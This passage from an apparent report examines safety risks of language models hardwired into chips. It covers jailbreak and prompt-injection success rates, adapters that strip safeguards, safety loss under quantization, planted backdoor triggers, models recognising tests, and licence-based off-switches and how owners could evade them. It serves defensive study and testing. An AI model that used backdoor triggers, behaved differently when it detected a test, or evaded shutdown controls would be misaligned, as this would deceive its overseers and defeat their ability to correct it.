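The best measurement of this comes from the early days of ChatGPT. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online over a year. It tested prompts from the major jailbreak communities on three versions of GPT-3.5, using questions OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering.

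| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success of the jailbreaks | Success of the most effective one | Success without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 41.6% |

The jailbreaks worked about as well in June as in March, and failed only after OpenAI changed something before November. They would still work about two times in three on a device with the March version built in.

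The change OpenAI made may matter more to makers of hardwired chips than the size of the drop. The November version answered plain forbidden questions as often as before, so it had not become more cautious in general. But it refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. If this was a separate filter, an operator could put a similar one in front of a hardwired model. The safeguard was fragile, though, and small changes to the wording of the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48 percent to as much as 86 percent.

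More recent results also suggest that an old model is easier to attack than newer ones. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and counted an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the harmful question. Newer models generally resisted better, most clearly within a single family. Smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated attack well enough to produce a useful answer. This limitation may protect the HC1's small model for now, but the protection will weaken as chips begin to hold larger models.

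A fixed model gives defenders one advantage, which is that they know exactly which model they have to protect. Over the years, they can collect the jailbreaks that work on it and train a filter to recognise them. The filter helps only if it reaches the device and is kept up to date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

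Piet and colleagues then tried retraining the detector every week on recent prompts, using its own judgments as labels instead of human ones. At a setting that flagged only one harmless prompt in a thousand, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 percent. They treated the language model itself as fixed, because retraining it is slow and expensive, so their experiment resembles a hardwired chip with an updatable filter. But the method needs a steady supply of recent prompts, which the maker of an offline device doesn't have, unlike a company running its own servers. It also struggled with completely new kinds of attack, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to fool the detector.

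### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence are much harder to stop. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants, the success rates rose above 90 percent for most of them. Two defences that relied on careful prompting let through as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95 percent of adaptive attacks.

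These results cast doubt on repairs that researchers have tested only on fixed collections of jailbreaks, including the adapter that cut successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B to below 1 percent. They also suggest that relying on safety training done before manufacture is risky, because the maker of a hardwired model gets one attempt at that training and attackers can study the result for as long as the chips last.

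*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) notes that simple jailbreaks increasingly fail on newer models, but that attackers who learn from each refusal remain a credible threat.

Someone who owns the chip can also attempt far more attacks than a customer of a hosted service, whose provider can limit requests or close the account. Anthropic's outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts against its newest filter. At its advertised speed, an HC1 could generate 198,000 answers of 500 tokens each in about 97 minutes. An automated attacker could search for jailbreaks overnight, and any it found would work on every chip of the same type.

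### The parts that remain exposed

#### Adapters

A chip that accepts adapters may accept harmful ones. The most relevant evidence is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI. The team removed the safeguards from all 21 open-weight models it tested while preserving most of their abilities. Five of the models had received extra training to resist such tampering. Saad Hossain, who led the study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe after people modify it.

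Much of this result depends on being able to change the model, which the owner of a hardwired chip can do only through its rewritable parts. That restriction offers little protection if the chip accepts any adapter. Hossain and colleagues scored harmful answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. The average score was 0.82 after retraining all the weights and 0.81 after training only an adapter. Earlier experiments showed that adapters can restore refusals with very few added weights, and it seems they can also remove refusals almost as completely as full retraining can. Even adapters trained on harmless material made the models somewhat less safe.

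Keeping the weights secret would give some protection, because an attacker normally needs a copy of the model to train an adapter for it. The public version of Llama is a close substitute for the HC1's model, although nobody has tested how well a harmful adapter trained on it would work with the chip's compressed weights. If a model's developer has never released the weights, the attacker would first have to extract them or build a good imitation of the model. The maker therefore faces a tradeoff, because releasing a software copy would let owners repair an abandoned chip but would also let them remove its safeguards.

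A chip without adapter memory avoids most of this. However, the HNLPU's rewritable token tables would need protection, and software on the host in Li's design could alter the numbers passing between layers. Hossain and colleagues tested one attack of this general type and found comparatively mild effects on models with seven or eight billion weights.

#### Context and host software

The model's context has to be rewritable, and an attacker can insert hostile instructions into it without touching the device by putting them in a web page or document that the model will read.

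*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions of this kind found on real web pages. They worked on small models in 50 of 1,200 trials (4.2 percent), compared with 5 of 800 (0.6 percent) for closed-source models. Medium-sized models also had a rate of 0.6 percent, so the weakness seems to come with small size rather than with open weights. Small models also detected the instructions less often, in 4.8 percent of trials compared with 25.1 percent for closed-source models. A hardwired chip with a small model would probably share this weakness, and the maker could not train it away. Switching the chip off clears the hostile text from the SRAM, but a host that saves conversations may load it again.

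The host is also an ordinary computer with the usual security flaws. Malware on it could delete the standing instructions, disable the filter or change the rule for choosing tokens, and the fixed weights would not prevent any of this.

### Tampering, theft and misuse by the owner

A hardwired chip is safer from tampering by outsiders than the same model on an ordinary device, provided that the chip accepts only adapters signed by its maker and protects the software around it. Toys and hospital devices would benefit most, because their owners want the safeguards to stay in place. A designer could make tampering even harder by leaving out the adapter memory, but the maker would then lose its best way to repair the model. That seems unwise for most products, since a flaw in the model is more likely than a forged signature.

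Hardwiring a model into a chip does not protect its weights from theft if they are already public. If they are secret, hardwiring makes casual copying much harder and may reduce the number of places where the weight files are stored, but a well-funded competitor or government could probably afford to take a chip apart. Developers should assume that selling a hardwired frontier model will eventually give such a buyer the weights, or at least a good imitation of the model.

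Fixed weights do the most harm when the owner misuses the model. The owner can try jailbreaks without limit, share the ones that work and refuse any update that would block them. A signature check can keep out harmful adapters, but it can't stop an owner from entering jailbreak prompts. Safety training and filters therefore only delay a determined owner, and the delay gets shorter as more jailbreaks become public.

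A more lasting defence is to build the chip around a model that never learned the most dangerous material. Hossain and colleagues mention this approach but tested only models that rely on refusing. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the weights don't contain, although an owner could still supply some of it through the context. The developer has to choose what to leave out of training before the foundry receives the design.

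## What must be tested before the weights are manufactured?

The maker of a hardwired model also has to finish most of its testing before sending the design to the foundry. It has to test the version that will go into the chip, which differs from the model the developer released. Nobody appears to have published a safety test of the compressed Llama model in Taalas's HC1 chip. The studies below all used ordinary computers, so they are indirect evidence about hardwired chips, although some tested the same original Llama model.

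### How compression changes a model's safety

A weight rounded to 3 bits can take only eight values, which helps explain the loss of quality that Bajic concedes in the HC1. Li's proposed chip would also round activations to 8 bits. Li cites earlier research in which 4-bit and even 3-bit weights reduced benchmark accuracy by less than 1 percent, and a maker might take such a result as a sign that the model is still safe.

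*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows why checking a compressed model's text quality is not enough to establish that it is safe. The study compared 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine compressed versions, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by more than 8 points.

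*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, the model hardwired into the HC1, on 1,067 difficult safety questions. A second model judged the answers and agreed with human raters 92 percent of the time.

| Quantization method | Bits per weight | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1% |
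| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% |
| QUIP# | 2 | 84.3% |

The quantization method mattered more than the number of bits, since AQLM at 2 bits gave safer answers than QUIP# at 4. The ranking also varied by model, with QUIK the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral 7B. Human raters judged 7.4 percent of Llama's answers unsafe at 16 bits and 13.5 percent unsafe with QUIP# at 2 bits. The 2-bit version also produced gibberish or repeated text in 6.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for the original.

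A multiple-choice test of safety knowledge is cheaper to run, but it would have missed a much bigger change. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a copy of Llama whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. Its share of safe answers fell to 63 percent, but it scored 73.9 percent on the multiple-choice test, the same as the original. A model can choose the safe answer from a list and still write an unsafe one, so a maker has to test what the model writes.

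Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested 4-bit copies of three models with three to four billion weights each. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45 percent before compression, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. However, when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5 3B went on to write harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, up from 18 percent before compression. The third model did not change significantly.

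Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. On average, these had almost no effect, so the changes came from the particular pattern of the rounding errors. When Kaya halved Llama's real rounding errors, a standard measure of how well the model predicts text hardly changed, but the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks was still 5.8 percentage points lower.

This sensitivity may explain why studies disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points under AWQ. Kaya found no significant change in the same model under AWQ, but used different prompts and possibly different conversion software. Tests of someone else's 4-bit copy are therefore weak evidence about a maker's own copy. Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit numbers in the HC2, but testing will still be necessary because standard formats can also change a model's behavior.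 In MXFP4, one such format, Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreaks 16 points less often than the original model did.

Some quantization methods also train the model on a small set of examples to recover lost quality. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied three of these methods to Llama 2 7B Chat, which originally answered 0.3 percent of harmful requests. The 4-bit versions answered 17 to 42 percent after training on ten harmless examples and 71 to 85 percent after training on ten harmful ones. Using 8 bits instead of 4 helped only slightly. By contrast, none of Kaya's 8-bit copies, which had only been rounded, changed significantly. The examples used for compression therefore need as much scrutiny as the model's other training data. *Q-resafe* also offers a repair that retrains only the weights most important for safety, which a maker can use before the weights are built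 into the chip.

Leaving out layers is another way to fit a model on a small chip. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of California, Riverside, found that this can weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers tested models that answer questions about pictures, skipping some of the layers that process the picture. When they paired a harmful question with a harmless picture, the shortened LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers in 51 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the question set.

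The researchers then retrained the language part of the model to work safely with the shortened picture processing. Harmful answers fell from 50.6 to 10.5 percent on one set of questions and from 64.6 to 38 percent on another, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Bernstein (2025), in *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, the university's own account, reports that the retrained model reliably refused dangerous questions, but in some of the paper's tests it still answered more than a third of them. A maker that trims a model should expect retraining to restore part of the lost safety, and must retrain before manufacture.

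### Testing the chip's arithmetic

Two machines with identical weights can still behave differently if they round other numbers differently. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights of eleven models unchanged and compressed only the KV cache, the stored record of the conversation. With the cache at 4 bits, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 90 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Mistral 7B answered 15 percent of those it had refused, although its ability to predict text had barely changed. Llama 3.1 answered 1.7 percent at 3 bits and 58 percent at 2 bits.

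These results matter for hardwired chips because designers have a strong reason to compress the conversation, which has to fit into a small on-chip memory. They would probably also build the number format into the circuits. Xu and colleagues recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals, in some cases by keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. A chip could do the same only if its designers had built in support for it.

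A rough simulation may not reveal the problem. When the researchers simulated 8-bit storage with evenly spaced values, Qwen answered only 0.2 percent of the requests it had refused before. With two 8-bit formats that real GPUs use, it answered 7.1 and 30.3 percent. The less precise of these formats uses five bits for the exponent and two for the fraction, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and it would store 1.1 as 1. Evenly spaced 8-bit values between −2 and 2 are about 0.016 apart, so 1.1 would hardly change. The maker therefore can't rely on a test of just any 8-bit version and needs to test one that rounds every number exactly as the chip will.

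### Behaviour that tests may never trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included poisoned documents. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

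Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, but Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning. The model answered harmful requests when they contained the trigger and refused them otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but a hardwired model can't receive that training after manufacture.

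Testers are very unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by chance. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The model's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶ different nine-token sequences.

Researchers have therefore built scanners that look for traces of a trigger. Microsoft's scanner collects text that the model has memorised and searches it for suspicious phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in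 LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 random samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it.

Another scanner, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), reads the weights without running the model. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 when the attacker knew how the scanner worked and planned around it. A clean scan is therefore useful mainly for ruling out attackers who did not plan for the scanner. The maker should scan the compressed weights as well as the original ones, because an attacker can design a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized (Egashira and colleagues, cited by Kaya).

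A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model in each company's family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found signs of the same ability inside all six open-weight models it examined, the smallest of which had seven billion weights.

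A model can recognise a test without acting on it, but studies reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that models that remark on being tested also refuse more, which inflates their safety scores. This is probably a small problem for the HC1's Llama and a larger one for the frontier model planned for the HC2. A maker could use the *EvalDetectBench* software to measure how recognisable each test is and replace the most obvious ones.

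Other answers are correct on the day of the test and become wrong later. Meta gives December 2023 as the end of Llama 3.1's training data, so the model's newest training data was more than two years old when the HC1 appeared. If a device with that model lasts ten years, it may recommend a medicine that regulators have since withdrawn or a helpline that has closed. A maker can't test the model on events that haven't happened, but testers can ask about events after the training data ended and check whether the model responds that it doesn't know. They can also contradict something the model learned by putting a newer fact in the context, and check which one it uses. If it keeps using the old fact, updated instructions won't correct it after sale.

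### How long serious flaws take to surface

Nobody appears to have collected systematic data on how long after a model's release people find its serious flaws. In the cases with clear dates, the delay varies widely.

| Flaw | Model or update released | Flaw reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters users and supports delusions | April 2025 | April 2025 | A few days |
| Researchers get around Claude Fable 5's safeguards | June 2026 | June 2026 | At most three days |
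| Llama 3.1 8B gives more than twice as many unsafe answers under one 4-bit method | July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 months |
| LLaVA-1.5 loses safeguards when it skips picture-processing layers | October 2023 | November 2024 | 13 months |
| Qwen 2.5 7B stops refusing when its stored conversation is compressed | September 2024 | June 2026 | 21 months |

The sample is small, and the reporting dates are publication dates, so someone may have known of a flaw earlier. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. Even so, it suggests that mass use and determined attackers expose some faults within days, while others stay hidden until a researcher thinks of the right test. The tests are fairly quick. Xu and colleagues' diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on a GPU, but in September 2024 few people would have thought to check whether a compressed conversation record affects refusals.

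If a developer sent its weights to Taalas on the day it released a model, the first two flaws in the table would have been discovered during the two months Taalas needs to make the cards, and the other three after the cards were finished. The production time is therefore too short to serve as the testing period.

Taalas used a model that had been public for about a year and a half, so other people had had time to study it thoroughly at no cost to the company. Choosing an older open-weight model may be a maker's cheapest safety measure, but the chip will be less capable and the compressed version of the model will still need its own tests.

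### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a result leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

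After 30,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail once in 10,000 uses. If a million devices were each used ten times a day, there would be 10 million uses and, at that rate, 1,000 failures a day. To show that there would be at most one failure a day, the maker would need 30 million trials without a failure.

Producing that many answers is feasible. At its advertised speed, one HC1 could generate 30 million answers of 500 tokens in about ten days, though the maker would have to use slower hardware before the chip exists. Checking the answers is harder. In one of Kaya's tests, an automatic judge found harmful content in 21 percent of Qwen's replies, while Kaya labeled 38 percent as harmful. The gap arose partly because the test cut many replies short. If a judge detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, and 30,000 apparently clean trials are still consistent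 with a failure rate of one in 5,000 uses.

The trials also have to be independent. Rewording 300 questions a hundred times each gives 30,000 prompts, but many of them test the same thing. If the maker retrains the model to remove a failure, the result is a new model and the count restarts from zero.

Small samples can also make a safety tool look better than it is. Kadadekar describes a quick check for changes in how a compressed model words its refusals. The check flagged all ten versions that had lost refusals without a clear loss of quality, but that result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent.

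The 3/n limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Attackers deliberately repeat inputs that make the model fail, and those inputs may never come up even in 30 million random trials. A backdoor trigger is the extreme case, because ordinary users might never type it. A maker can therefore use random trials to bound the rate of accidental failures, but needs a separate measure for attacks, such as how many hours skilled people take to find one that works.

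### A release test

The maker should first freeze everything that will determine the chip's behaviour, including the compressed weights, the number formats, the standing instructions and any adapter the chip will ship with. It should record a digital fingerprint of the whole set to confirm later that the foundry received what the testers approved. After any change, even to the examples used for compression, it should rerun the tests that the change could affect.

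The next step is to emulate the chip in software, down to the rounding of each number. An FPGA would be closer to the final hardware, but Li's FPGA could not hold even a small network, so emulating a full model will usually require GPUs. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the emulator should give the same answer to a given prompt every time. When the first chips arrive, the maker can compare their answers with the emulator's, token by token, and treat any difference as a fault.

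Testers should then give the emulated model and the original the same prompts. Some answers will change in both directions by chance, so the net change matters more than any single answer. Of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 got compliance only from the original Llama and 13 only from the 4-bit copy. If compression had made no difference, the split should have been close to even. Instead, the copy's compliance rate was lower by (54 − 13) ÷ 400, or about 10 percentage points. The prompts should include harmless requests, to show whether the model has started refusing those too.

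After that, the maker should pay outside specialists to attack the emulated model, giving them enough time to learn from each refusal. They should attack it with and without its adapter, in case the adapter fails to load. They should also run backdoor scanners on the final weights.

A model that survives these attacks should first go to real users in rewritable form, on ordinary servers or on devices that accept updates. Because the use is real, there is no test for the model to recognise. If 10,000 people used it ten times a day for six months, they would use it about 18 million times. But people report few of the failures they see. If they reported one in a hundred, six months without a report would be equivalent to about 180,000 checked trials without a failure, and the model could still fail once in 60,000 uses. On a million devices, each used ten times a day, that would be about 170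 failures a day. Six months would also have been too short to reveal three of the five flaws in the table, so a year seems a sensible minimum for toys or medical devices.

The first chips should go into the maker's own servers, as the HC1 did, where the maker can switch them off. This stage can reveal problems that the emulator can't, because a model that answers almost instantly makes new uses practical. For example, a program might call it thousands of times a minute with nobody reading the answers.

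Sales to customers can then start with a small batch. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses and each device is used about ten times a day, a batch of 10,000 devices will produce about 300 failures in its first month, while a million devices would produce 30,000. The maker should wait for evidence from one batch before ordering the next. Production takes about two months, so a maker that orders 50,000 chips a month without waiting will have about 100,000 unsold chips in production when someone finds a flaw. The maker should also decide before the first batch which findings would stop the second, because once it has promised deliveries it will have a financial reason to call a flaw minor.

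## Can the maker monitor or switch off a hardwired model after sale?

The maker needs to hear about failures in the first batch sold before it can judge the next batch. Taalas's HC1 holds the conversation in SRAM, which is erased when the power goes off, so a lasting record of a failure exists only if the software around the chip saves one. That record reaches the maker only if the device has a connection or someone sends the device in for repair. Taalas launched the HC1 in servers it controls, so the evidence about sold devices comes by analogy from phones, data-centre chips and designs that exist only on paper.

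### What a sold device can report

While a device is offline, the maker learns only what users choose to report. When the device is connected, the host software can also send reports, but the maker would need uploads of whole conversations to learn as much as it could from a hosted model's logs.

| Source | What the maker learns | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | That something stopped working; a harmful answer causes no crash, so it won't appear here | Low, unless the report includes a copy of the memory, which can contain the conversation |
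| Counts of blocked requests | Whether the filter is blocking more than before; nothing about what it missed | Low for totals over many devices; a count from one home says something about the people in it |
| Complaints | The exact words and the setting, but only for failures that users notice and bother to report | Low, because the user chooses what to send, though it may include other people's words |
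| Logs read out at service | Whole conversations, often months late, and only from devices that come in | High, since anyone who gets hold of the device may be able to read them too |
| Uploaded conversations | Nearly everything | Highest |

People often buy a device that runs its model locally because nobody else can read what they ask it. A maker that uploads every conversation gives up this selling point. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that carelessly designed reporting mechanisms in AI hardware could help governments increase surveillance and could expose trade secrets. The warning concerns data centres, but a reporting channel in a home device carries the same risk.

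Asking owners to consent to monitoring protects their privacy but skews the results. The owner controls the host software and can block or fake its reports, and someone searching for jailbreaks has the most reason to do so. Voluntary reports will therefore show accidental failures much better than deliberate misuse.

### How phone makers handle it

Phone makers already run language models whose conversations they don't normally see. Google's developer documentation for Gemini Nano, a small model for Android phones, describes a system service called AICore that downloads the model, updates it and runs it for apps. AICore has no direct access to the internet and keeps no record of a request or its answer after handling it. Google can send out a corrected model, but without those records it has to learn about the fault in some other way.

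Apple opened its on-device model to app developers in 2025. Its documentation explains how they can send Apple a bad answer along with the prompt that produced it. Apple corrects the model through operating system updates. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers must train a new one when the model changes. A hardwired model has the small advantage that it never changes, so its adapters keep working.

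Apple has also described a way to learn what many users do without learning what any one of them does. For its custom emoji feature, it asks phones whose owners share analytics whether they have seen a particular phrase, and the phones add random noise to their answers. A simple version of this technique shows both its appeal and its limits. Suppose each device answers truthfully three times in four and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If a share q of devices has met a certain fault, the share that answers yes is

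3/4 × q + 1/4 × (1 − q) = 1/4 + q/2.

If 30 percent of devices answer yes, q is about 10 percent. Three-quarters of the yes answers are false, so a yes from one device proves little about its owner.

The noise also hides rare faults. With n devices, chance alone moves the share of yes answers by about 0.43/√n. For a fault to shift the share by three times that amount, the maker needs nearly 70,000 devices if one in a hundred has met the fault, and nearly 700 million if one in ten thousand has. A maker with a million devices would never detect the rarer fault this way, although a hundred of its customers would have met it, and could learn more from a single complaint that quotes the model's answer than from all the statistics.

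### How a licence can switch off a chip

Finding a fault helps less if the maker can't stop the model. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes an off-switch for data-centre chips that would work even on a stolen chip in an unknown place. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across the chip. Each performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it has usage allowance left.

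The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number with a private key and returns the signature as the licence. The block checks the licence against a public key fixed in mask ROM and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance. Every operation uses one unit, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

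The random number prevents an owner from using one licence twice. With the small RSA key from the earlier example (product 33, public exponent 3), the signature for the random number 4 is 16. If the block's next random number is 5, the old licence fails, because 16³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, not 5. Petrie uses a different signature method and numbers so much larger that a block would almost certainly never repeat one. The chip also holds no secret for an attacker to extract, since the public key can check signatures but not make them.

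A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would equal about 0.5 percent of the transistors in Nvidia's H100, or 0.75 percent of those in an HC1. In a hardwired model, a designer could place the blocks where numbers pass from one layer to the next.

Nobody appears to have built a hardwired chip that its maker can monitor or switch off after sale. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 hardware governance mechanisms and classed embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari (2026) notes that simpler licensing is already sold commercially, as in Intel On Demand, where a licence unlocks features of a processor.

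*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest working hardware, a gate built on an FPGA in front of a circuit that does a language model's multiplications. A separate authority seals each job with a secret key and a sequence number, and the gate releases a job only if it is intact and newer than the last. In tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs, blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones and added about 10 microseconds per job. One pass through the model took 210 jobs, adding about 2.1 milliseconds, while the HC1 takes only about 59 microseconds per token. A hardwired chip would therefore have to check a licence far less often than this gate checks jobs. El-Hadedy also leaves physical attacks out of scope, but the owner of a sold device has physical access to the hardware.

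### An expiring licence or a stop command

A maker could instead build in a stop command, a signed message that switches the chip off. Petrie rejects this because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is offline or shielded. With an expiring licence, by contrast, the chip stops if no renewal arrives.

| What happens | Device with a stop command | Device with an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
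| The maker finds a dangerous flaw | It stops if it is online; otherwise it keeps running | It stops when its current licence runs out |
| The owner blocks the connection | It keeps running | It stops when its current licence runs out |
| The network fails | Nothing changes | It stops if the failure outlasts the licence |
| The maker closes down | It keeps running, and nobody can stop it | It stops for good unless someone takes over the key |
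| The maker loses the signing key | Nobody can stop it any more | It stops for good |
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop any device that is online | The thief can keep any device running |

A longer licence lets a device keep working through a longer network outage, but it also delays the shutdown of a faulty model by the same amount. If a device receives a new 30-day licence every day, it will survive an outage of almost 30 days, and a faulty model can keep running for just as long after the maker stops issuing licences.

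Petrie's scheme would also need changes for consumer products. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, which suits a data centre but not a toy that a child switches off every night. The toy would need a new licence every morning, so an offline toy would not work. The chip could burn a fuse for each portion of the allowance it uses, which would keep the count when the power is off.

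*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes an offline licence with both a budget and an expiry date. Enforcing the date requires a clock that the chip's owner can't turn back, while the budget needs only a counter. The budget limits how many more answers a faulty model can give, but doesn't determine when it stops. For example, a licence for 150,000 tokens would cover ten answers of 500 tokens a day for a month. Someone who asks one question a day could make it last ten months, and a program running an HC1 at full speed would use it up in nine seconds.

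This kind of licence would also let the maker notice heavy use without reading any conversations. An owner who wanted to make 198,000 jailbreak attempts, as many as Anthropic's testers made against its filter, would need about 660 of these licences. The maker could refuse them or ask why the owner needs so many. But the maker would also learn from every renewal roughly how much a household talks to its device, and an owner might reasonably object to that.

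The authority could also attach conditions to a licence. If the maker corrects a fault with a new filter or adapter, the licence could specify the oldest version of that filter or adapter the chip may run with. Owners who hadn't installed the correction would lose the use of their product when their licences ran out. Petrie suggests similar conditions for ordinary chips, with licences that permit only certain weights or approved tasks.

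Some designs slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research institute, in which a GPU falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. An HC1 slowed this much would still produce 170 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads, so its owner would notice little in conversation. But the 198,000 jailbreak attempts would take nearly a week instead of 97 minutes.

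Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, favour slowing a chip over shutting it down, because a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. In their simulation of an Nvidia A100 GPU, restricting its fast memory cut performance by up to 80 percent. This works by delaying data that the processor has to fetch, but a hardwired model doesn't fetch its weights. The equivalent for a hardwired model would probably be a slower clock, which Ma and Forzani found effective but less selective.

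Before the chip goes to the factory, the maker has to decide whether to build in monitoring or an off switch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data-centre chips already in use will keep running for years outside any new system of hardware controls. The same would be true of hardwired chips sold without an off switch.

### When the switch itself does harm

An outage that blocks licence renewal could disable working products. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, satellite links as a backup and, if necessary, carrying the licences on storage devices. A data centre could manage that, but a household device in a flooded town would stop during the emergency, when its owner might most want it.

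Someone also has to hold the key. *Resourced Authority* calls this role the locus of governance authority, and lists a regulator and an escrow arrangement among the possible holders. A maker that held the key alone could stop renewing licences for a product that still worked, in order to sell its successor. A government could use the key against people or countries it disliked. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, since many states will refuse to depend on a switch that another state controls.

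Splitting the key helps with several of these problems. If five organisations each hold a part and any three can issue a licence, two of them can lose their parts without stopping any devices, and a thief who steals two parts can't issue anything. The maker's bankruptcy is harder to prepare for. Each licence has to be made for a new random number that the chip generates, so the maker can't prepare licences in advance. Someone has to take over the key and keep the service running for as long as people own the devices.

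A public key in mask ROM is as permanent as the model, so the maker can't replace it in existing chips if a thief copies the private key or someone learns to forge signatures. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches to limit how many chips one theft affects. Petrie also recommends using different signature methods in different blocks of the same chip.

Each of Petrie's blocks has its own allowance, and the chip becomes useless because halted blocks introduce errors into its calculations. If a few blocks ran out slightly before the others, a hardwired model might briefly give wrong answers instead of none. Even rounding errors can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. A product with this switch would need a second control that stops output before any block runs out.

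### The dispute over kill switches

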